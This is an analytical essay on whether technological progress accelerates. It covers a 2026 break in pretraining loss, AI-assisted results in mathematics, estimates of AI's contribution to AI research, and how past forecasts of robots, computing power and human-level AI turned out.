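Suppose each technology multiplies the computation a dollar buys by 1,000, or about ten doublings, over 20 years, and its successor starts immediately. Computation per dollar then doubles every two years across the whole series, even though each technology levels off. If each successor arrives ten years late, the doubling time is three years. If one never arrives, growth stops. The equation for an S-curve doesn't include a successor, so Kurzweil's model rests on the disputed assumption that one will arrive. To get acceleration, he must also assume that later curves come sooner or climb higher.

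There is some reason to expect a successor when improvement in an established technology slows. Customers still want improvement, so money and engineers move to alternatives that were not worth pursuing before, as happened with GPUs when progress in ordinary processors slowed. But demand cannot make an alternative physically possible or cheap. Airlines, for example, would have welcomed a successor to the subsonic jet but still fly it after more than sixty years.

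Kurzweil's record of five computing technologies includes only four handovers from one to the next. If each handover had a one-in-six chance of failing, all four would still succeed almost half the time. People also chose computing as their example because its handovers had succeeded.

AI provides a recent example of a handover. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between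 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, but then improved rapidly in 2026. Pretraining had stalled without reaching its ceiling, so a flat stretch is not always the top of an S-curve.

### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate loss, or log-perplexity, the usual measure of pretraining. After the words "I really like", for example, a model assigns some probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every word or part of a word in a text. A lower loss means better prediction.

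In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the models' loss on the company's own computer code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right answer a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively (e to the power of minus the loss).

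METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, then analysed the 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to their loss over time, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation should lower the loss by less than the one before.

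The factor of seven compares one fast year with an average over a period when progress had mostly stalled. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 with a loss about 0.08 below that of GPT-3.5. At the average rate before the break, 0.022 a year, a decline of that size would take more than three and a half years, so nearly all the progress before 2026 came at the beginning.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the break that does not depend on AI systems doing research. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then also use computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit. gw does not claim to be certain, but regards this as the explanation that others have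 to beat. It fits the timing well, but releasing a backlog cannot sustain fast progress for long, so the explanation will become much weaker if loss keeps falling at this pace through 2027.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, which may have hidden some progress in the middle years. Mowshowitz himself doubts that the break is an artefact.

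Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's corresponding curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, but two broader indices of capability do not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

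Progress on other measures of capability had sped up earlier. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this horizon used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months among newer models. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures accelerated around the time developers introduced models trained to reason at length. The fourth, which allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, followed a single straight line.

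*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents were not yet good enough. A simpler explanation is that both companies scaled up reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If each company gets one such speedup, the industry as a whole has not sped up twice.

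### Discoveries in mathematics and software

Mathematics shows the clearest acceleration outside AI itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's progress was not only on conjectures that a single counterexample can refute.

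Solving 32 problems in six months is almost 70 times the average rate from 1992 to 2025, which is strong evidence that AI can speed up research. But the list is fixed. At the same pace, the other 68 problems would last only about another year, and the count would then stop even if mathematics kept advancing.

Spending on each problem cannot explain the jump. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model, and 63 per cent of these results were full solutions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, which puts the total for all 372 below $400,000, excluding failed attempts. The large expense was training the model, so that is the spending relevant to the comparison.

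Progress elsewhere was uneven. In August, METR's *Q* (2026) examined public records of discovery in several fields. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six security flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven data series on the efficiency of algorithms, including those for chess software, data compression and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

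One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has changed since. It describes how the work of multiplying two very large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six human improvements after 2010 lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's AI then lowered it to exactly 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported in November 2026, a drop about fifty times as large. This does not necessarily make AI training cheaper, because the exponent describes very large tables. The contest to train a language model is more relevant to the feedback Good had in mind, and by August only five of its improvements were credited to AI.

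### Higher spending or AI doing research?

A company can improve its models by buying more chips, using cheaper ones or finding better methods. As noted in the discussion of chip prices, Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and its cost 3.5-fold. Cunningham and his colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective computation, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 46 per cent of that growth, cheaper computing for 13 per cent and better methods for 41 per cent.

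Only the last part could come from AI doing research, and until recently people did nearly all of that work too. The research was also expensive. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Much of the progress in methods came from the choice of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models.

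The break of 2026 cannot be divided in the same way, because OpenAI published loss by date and not by the computation used. Raschka asked for a chart of loss against computation. If the newer models lie on the old curve in that chart, the improvement came from more computation. If they lie below it, methods improved, though the chart would not show whether people or machines had improved them.

Evidence that AI now helps with the work comes mostly from the companies and their staff. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers put the figure at about four times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, infers from this that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation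 used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure effort and code, and people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether this help is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as growth that speeds up even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. They avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement" because, as METR (2026) explains, some people use it for any feedback at all and others only for full automation. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

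- the return to research, or how much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster, which they put at about 1;
- the percentage by which one more point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort;
- the response of capability to better methods, about 6.5 points for each unit of logarithmic growth in efficiency.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points. If its researchers became four times as productive in that time, each point added about 9 per cent (ln 4 divided by 16), which is below the threshold. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean about 4 per cent per point.

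The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. The authors cite another estimate, that methods improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. With research effort growing as before, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. The calculation therefore can't settle the question, and the authors think the effect of each point is rising.

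A shortage of chips may also limit how much AI research can speed up. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and if nothing can replace those chips, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting to use them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used records from four companies between 2014 and 2024 to test whether research labour can replace computation. One version of their model suggested that it can, and the other that it cannot. Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so progress in methods could stall if the supply of chips did.

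AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of its original level, and no further progress on that step can bring it below 50%. Cunningham and his colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips and better models. This feedback loop can speed up progress even if AI does no research, but it depends on customers and investors, and the need to build data centres slows it down. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, though outside investment still pays for most of their spending.

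Even if AI research accelerated explosively, other technologies might not keep up. Software and mathematics are unusual because a computer can check an answer in seconds, so researchers can try thousands of ideas quickly. A new battery or drug needs months or years of physical tests. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

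## How past forecasts turned out

People have extrapolated the growth of computers and robots for decades, and the target dates of many of their forecasts have now passed. These forecasts are a harder test than a curve fitted afterwards, because the forecasters could not adjust their assumptions to match the outcome.

### American robots in the 1980s

In the early 1980s, American magazines announced a robot revolution in the country's factories. The writer Pat Choate warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs as the economy "robotizes". Others expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, and Newsweek printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots.

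In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983), Hunt and Hunt of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, tried to make more careful forecasts. The robot makers they interviewed deplored the wilder predictions. Even the most optimistic industry experts expected no more than 150,000 American robots by 1990, so the predicted 1.5 million technicians would have meant at least ten for every robot. Hunt and Hunt estimated that about 7,000 robots were at work at the end of 1982 and forecast 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. They expected these robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs and create 32,000 to 64,000.

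The forecast was a range because small differences in annual growth compound quickly. From 6,800 robots, growth of 30 per cent a year gives about 55,000 after eight years, and growth of 40 per cent gives about 100,000.

Most other forecasts were higher. The Robot Institute of America, the trade association, expected 75,000 to 100,000 robots. Two financial analysts also made forecasts: Paul Aron expected about 95,000 and Laura Conigliaro about 122,000. A University of Michigan survey of experts implied about 150,000, as did the growth forecast of Joseph Engelberger, whose company made the Unimate. Esquire's *Industrial Robots* (1983) forecast between 100,000 and 200,000.

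The United States had 37,000 robots in 1991, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*. The growth rates below assume 7,000 robots at the end of 1982 and eight years of growth.

| Forecaster | Robots by 1990 | Growth needed per year | Forecast divided by 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 28% | 1.4 |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | 35–39% | 2.0–2.7 |
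| Aron | About 95,000 | 38% | 2.6 |
| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| Michigan survey, Engelberger | 150,000 | 47% | 4.1 |
| Reported in 1991 | 37,000 | 23% | 1.0 |

The number of robots grew by 23 per cent a year, which is fast for almost any industry but five percentage points below the rate the lowest forecast required. After eight years, the country had a quarter fewer robots than the minimum Hunt and Hunt thought reasonable.

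The number of robots did eventually reach the forecast range. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives a trade association estimate of 53,000, based on figures to September 1994, so the number reached the low end about four years late. Assembly Magazine's *North American Robot Suppliers Almost Set Sales Record* (2001) puts it at about 110,000, so it reached the high end about ten years late. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983 and later ran its parent body, says in LaWell's *That Was Then* (2017) that the industry didn't reach the numbers expected of it until 2005. He may have had the more optimistic forecasts in mind.

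The job forecasts were much less accurate. The American robot makers still in business in 1989 employed 1,345 people, according to the Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*. Newsweek's job forecast for 1990 was about 600 times as high.

### Why robot sales stalled

For four years the forecast looked accurate. The Chicago Fed's *Robots* (1987) reproduces the trade association's shipment figures of 3,060 robots in 1983, 5,137 in 1984, and about 6,200 in each of 1985 and 1986. Adding these to the original 7,000 gives roughly 27,600 by the end of 1986, slightly more than the 26,900 that growth of 40 per cent a year would have produced. The sum is rough, because it ignores exports, scrapped machines and some imports, but it puts the robot population near the top of the forecast range. From that estimate, growth to 37,000 in 1990 averaged less than 8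 per cent a year.

General Motors accounted for about 40 per cent of the robot market, according to a Tech Monitor note from the time of the slump. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990, but then it cancelled several large orders. GMFanuc, its joint venture with a Japanese robot maker, lost $90 million in orders from car companies that blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. IBM, General Electric and Westinghouse left the business. In the third quarter of 1989, American customers ordered only 672 robots, an annual rate of about 2,700.

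GM's plan also depended on assembly robots that did not yet work well. GM expected to go from 17 of them in 1980 to 5,000 in 1990, and to install three-quarters of them after 1985. Hunt and Hunt wrote that assembly was still "incredibly complex" for the robots of the time. An assembly robot has to fit parts together rather than follow a fixed path as welding and painting robots do, and this difficulty is an example of Moravec's paradox.

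The Commerce Department blamed both the buyers and the makers of robots. American factories had plenty of unskilled labour that cost less than robots, and much of their machinery was too old to work easily with robots. American robots were often too complicated, and customers had unrealistic hopes of how much they would raise productivity. The Chicago Fed agreed that designers had spent too much effort imitating human workers, but added that many people in the industry blamed timid customers instead.

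Hunt and Hunt foresaw much of this. They warned that companies lacked trained staff, that a system of four to six robots could cost over $1 million, that managers wanted their money back in two or three years, and that small firms would not take the risk. They still forecast too many robots. The American economy grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1990, faster than the 3.5 per cent in their optimistic scenario, so a weak economy can't explain the error.

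Even in Japan, the country most enthusiastic about robots, their number seems to have grown more slowly than forecasters expected in America. The US International Trade Commission counted about 50,000 robots outside the Communist countries in 1982, of which 64 per cent, or about 32,000, were in Japan. The Associated Press gives 176,000 for Japan in 1991, a 5.5-fold rise, while the American number rose 5.3-fold. The two Japanese counts may use different definitions of a robot.

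The forecasters in this episode had only a few years of data to extrapolate. The data showed fast growth from a tiny base, mostly in one industry, and they assumed that other industries would follow. Much the same is true of current forecasts for humanoid robots.

### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

Forecasters of computing had far more data. In 1997 the Association for Computing Machinery turned 50 and asked what the next 50 years would bring. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Bell and Gray (1997) thought it "safe to predict" that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997. If processing, storage and networks kept improving by 60 per cent a year, they would be 10 billion times as powerful. Gordon Bell had led research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and Jim Gray was the database researcher whose growth curves appeared in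 the discussion of computing prices.

A 100,000-fold gain over 50 years works out at 26 per cent a year if growth is steady. By 2026, after 29 years, computers should be about 800 times as powerful on the lower path and 830,000 times on the upper one. However, Bell and Gray expected growth on the lower path to be faster at first. In a footnote, they adopt an industry roadmap in which the number of transistors on a chip rises 450-fold by 2010, after which growth of only 16 per cent a year is enough to complete the 100,000-fold gain. On that schedule, computers should be about 4,800 times as powerful by 2026.

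They did not define "powerful" precisely, and the result depends on the definition. One possible measure is the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer on the Linpack test, which times the solution of a large set of equations. In June 1997 the fastest was ASCI Red, an American machine that ran at 1.07 trillion operations a second. In June 2026 it was China's LineShine, at 2.198 million trillion (2.198 exaflops), according to the TOP500 ranking (2026). Speed therefore increased about two million times, more than twice what the upper path requires.

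Much of the gain came from building bigger machines. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores, while ASCI Red had 7,264 processors. Per core, the gain is about 1,100 times, which is close to the even version of the lower path. The other measures in the table come from the price series discussed earlier and cover shorter periods, so the table also shows what each path requires over the same number of years.

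| Measure | Period | Gain | Lower path | Upper path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | 1997–2026 | 2.1 million | 800 | 830,000 |
| Fastest supercomputer, per core | 1997–2026 | 1,100 | 800 | 830,000 |
| CPU computing per dollar | 2000–22 | About 100 | 160 | 31,000 |
| GPU computing per dollar | 2006–22 | About 70 | 40 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia AI chips, performance per dollar | 2016–25 | 37 | 8 | 69 |

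Ordinary processors have fallen short of even the "safe" path. GPUs and AI chips lie between the two paths, and only total spending on a single giant machine exceeds the upper one. The forecast has held up fairly well, but partly because its range was so wide. The upper figure for 2026 is about a thousand times the lower one, and by 2047 the ratio will be 100,000.

Growth at the top has also slowed. Frontier, an American machine, reached 1.1 exaflops in 2022, and the record took four years to double from there. That is growth of about 19 per cent a year, less than the lower path requires. LineShine kept its lead in November 2026 with the same score, and only 27 of the 500 systems on the list were new, the lowest turnover in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

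Bell and Gray also looked back at Bell's earlier forecasts. Those about software, such as speech recognition, "tended to be optimistic", while those about hardware were usually conservative. In 1975 he correctly predicted that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, which then cost $1 million, would sell for $8,000 in 1997. But he did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further and let manufacturers sell 100 million personal computers a year.

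The rule does not always hold. The roadmap that Bell and Gray relied on predicted 8-gigabyte memory chips by 2010. The largest chips in production that year held about half a gigabyte, so this hardware forecast was 16 times too high. It assumed that capacity would keep quadrupling every three years, as it had in the 1980s and 1990s, but growth slowed soon after the forecast was made.

### Forecasts tested on 53 technologies

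A few famous forecasts can't show how reliable extrapolation is in general, because people remember the ones that were strikingly right or wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided this problem with hindcasts. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each possible past date, they forecast later costs with a fixed rule, using only the data up to that date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

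Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology gets cheaper) and nₜ is a random shock. With no shocks, the cost would fall exponentially, as in Moore's law. With shocks, a bad year shifts the whole future path, because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. In the more common method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms, costs are supposed to return to the line after a bad year.

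To forecast, they take the average yearly change over the most recent years and extend it. The variance of the error, which is the average squared error in the logarithm, is then roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term in the bracket accounts for the new shocks that accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. An error in the slope has little effect on a forecast one year ahead, but the effect grows in proportion to τ, so its square grows with τ². More years of data reduce this term but not the first.

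In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of the transistor's cost fell by 0.50 a year, which is a 39 per cent annual fall in cost. The shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24 over 37 yearly changes. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is a fall of 5 in the logarithm, which would make transistors about 148 times cheaper. The forecast error has a variance of 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or about 0.73, and a standard deviation of 0.86. Two standard deviations either way amount to a factor of about 5.5, so a forecaster can be about 95 per cent confident that transistors will become between 27 and 820 times cheaper.

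That range is wide for one of the most regular trends in the history of technology. With only five years of data, it would grow from 12.7 to 30.

The simple formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, because good years tend to cluster, as do bad ones. With the correction that best fit the data, the transistor's range becomes roughly 15 to 1,500 times cheaper. The corrected formula described the errors in more than 6,000 hindcasts well, at every forecast length from one to twenty years, but Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit those same errors.

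These hindcasts also test for acceleration, although that was not their purpose. The rule assumes that each technology will keep improving at its recent percentage rate. If improvement usually sped up, actual costs would have come in below the forecasts, by a margin that grew with the forecast horizon. Instead, the forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and at long horizons progress was slightly slower than predicted. For a typical technology in the data, assuming a constant rate was about right or slightly too optimistic.

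Most of the 53 technologies in the sample are industrial chemicals and metals, and the data for many of them end around 1970, so the result is weak evidence about recent decades. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A real forecaster would not have known which ones to leave out, so removing them probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is.

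The data also show that computing improved unusually fast. Transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing all improved by more than 30 per cent a year, measured by the change in the logarithm. None of the other 48 technologies improved by more than 12 per cent a year, and most improved by less than 10. Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict, because the size of the shocks rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

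### Time or experience?

Engineers often prefer a different rule, that costs fall with experience rather than time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If the rule holds, a technology improves because people make more of it, and improvement slows when production does.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's rule on 51 of the same technologies. The test assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which gave the rule a large advantage, but it still did only slightly better than the simple time trend.

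Production of most successful products grows by a fairly steady percentage each year. Cumulative production grows even more steadily, because adding up many years averages out the good and bad ones, so its logarithm rises almost in a straight line over time. For transistors, that logarithm rose by 0.58 a year, and each 1 per cent increase in cumulative production went with a fall of about 0.85 per cent in cost. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.49 a year in the logarithm of cost, practically the same as the 0.50 estimated from the time trend.

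The two rules give different forecasts only when production growth changes sharply. If production experience drives costs, the collapse in American robot orders after 1986 would itself have slowed the improvement of American robots, but if time drives costs, the robots would have improved anyway. Past data mostly cannot show which rule is right.

In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched 5,498 articles and found only 25 studies that met their criteria for a test or application of trend extrapolation. They report that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best, and that it isn't yet clear whether newer methods based on machine learning do better than the older trend curves.

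### Forecasts of human-level machines

Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are harder to make and to score than forecasts of costs or robot counts, because ability has no standard unit. Early forecasts of machine abilities were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, no machine could do the work of a cleaner or a secretary. American factories were buying about 6,000 robots a year, mostly for jobs such as welding, painting and moving parts.

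In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. They were right that it would happen, but a company that had planned around their date would have been 29 years too early.

Simon extrapolated from a few early programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead used measurements to estimate how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. This approach was unpopular in the early 1970s. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

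Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, sets out how his own forecasts changed.

| When he made it | Computing he thought the brain needs (operations per second) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 1 trillion | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | Not revised | About 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
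| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold in 25 years, and his forecast date moved from the 1980s to 2030. He had reasons for each change. He first counted switching operations in the brain. Later he compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled up to the whole brain, at first by number of neurons and later by volume. But a forecast is not very precise when its target can change this much, even if the data on computer prices are good.

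These forecasts did well on hardware. In 2004 a university in Virginia linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10 trillion operations a second. By 2017 a $699 graphics card could do about 11 trillion, so the forecast from the mid-1980s came true a few years early and at a much lower price. This fits Bell and Gray's remark about conservative hardware forecasts.

The forecast of ability did not come true with it, since a computer with that card could not see, move and reason like a person in 2017. Computing power may have been necessary, but people also had to find suitable methods and train the systems, and training takes far more computation than running them. Moravec estimated when a machine might have enough power, and he sometimes wrote as if the rest would follow.

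In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil drew on his law of accelerating returns to make a long list of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019. People have since scored both lists. By Kurzweil's own count, 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009, or 86 per cent, were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, thought only about half were true or mostly true. Forbes judged a selection of them mostly inaccurate. The prediction that people would create most text by speaking to a computer was plainly false in 2009 and is doubtful now.

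Much of the disagreement comes from wording. If a prediction says that a device "is available" or is "commonly" used, a generous judge may accept a laboratory version or a niche product. Kurzweil's own grades are therefore weak evidence. But getting even half right is respectable for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, particularly since many would have sounded strange in 1999.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, his volunteers marked more than half of them as false. Longer forecasts are usually less accurate, so this alone does not refute the law. Kurzweil's prediction about the price of computing is a more direct test. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. That money was worth about $6,000 in 2019 and would have bought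 several good graphics cards, which together could perform fewer than 100 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so his figure was more than 200 times too high.

Moravec's forecast from the 1980s was based on a steady decline in costs and proved slightly too cautious. Kurzweil had better data more than ten years later, but he assumed that the decline would keep getting faster, and his forecast was far too bold. Measuring performance with the shorter numbers that AI uses would reduce his error considerably but not remove it.

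### Forecasts that were too slow

Adding a decade to any prediction about AI would have been a mistake in the 2020s, especially in mathematics. A sensible forecaster might have learned to do so, because for many years advances had come later than predicted.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best system then scored about 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022. The actual score was 50 per cent. Their forecasts were also about ten points too low on a broad test of academic knowledge, but slightly too high on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

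In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a median answer of 2035, and the specialists said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of new problems written by mathematicians, which can take an expert hours or days to solve. When it was released in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that its hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI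 reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Test scores tend to follow an S-curve, and it is hard to predict from the early scores how steep the middle will be. In this case the ratio of solved to unsolved problems rose from about 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, a nearly 800-fold increase in 14 months. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first few scores would have been wrong by years. During this period developers also began to train models to reason at length, which no one could have predicted from earlier scores.

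Some recent forecasts of AI have overestimated progress. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none. The forecasts that underestimated progress mostly concerned problems whose answers are easy to check. A driverless taxi has to cope with rare events in traffic, where a mistake can kill someone, so a 97.6 per cent success rate would be far too low.
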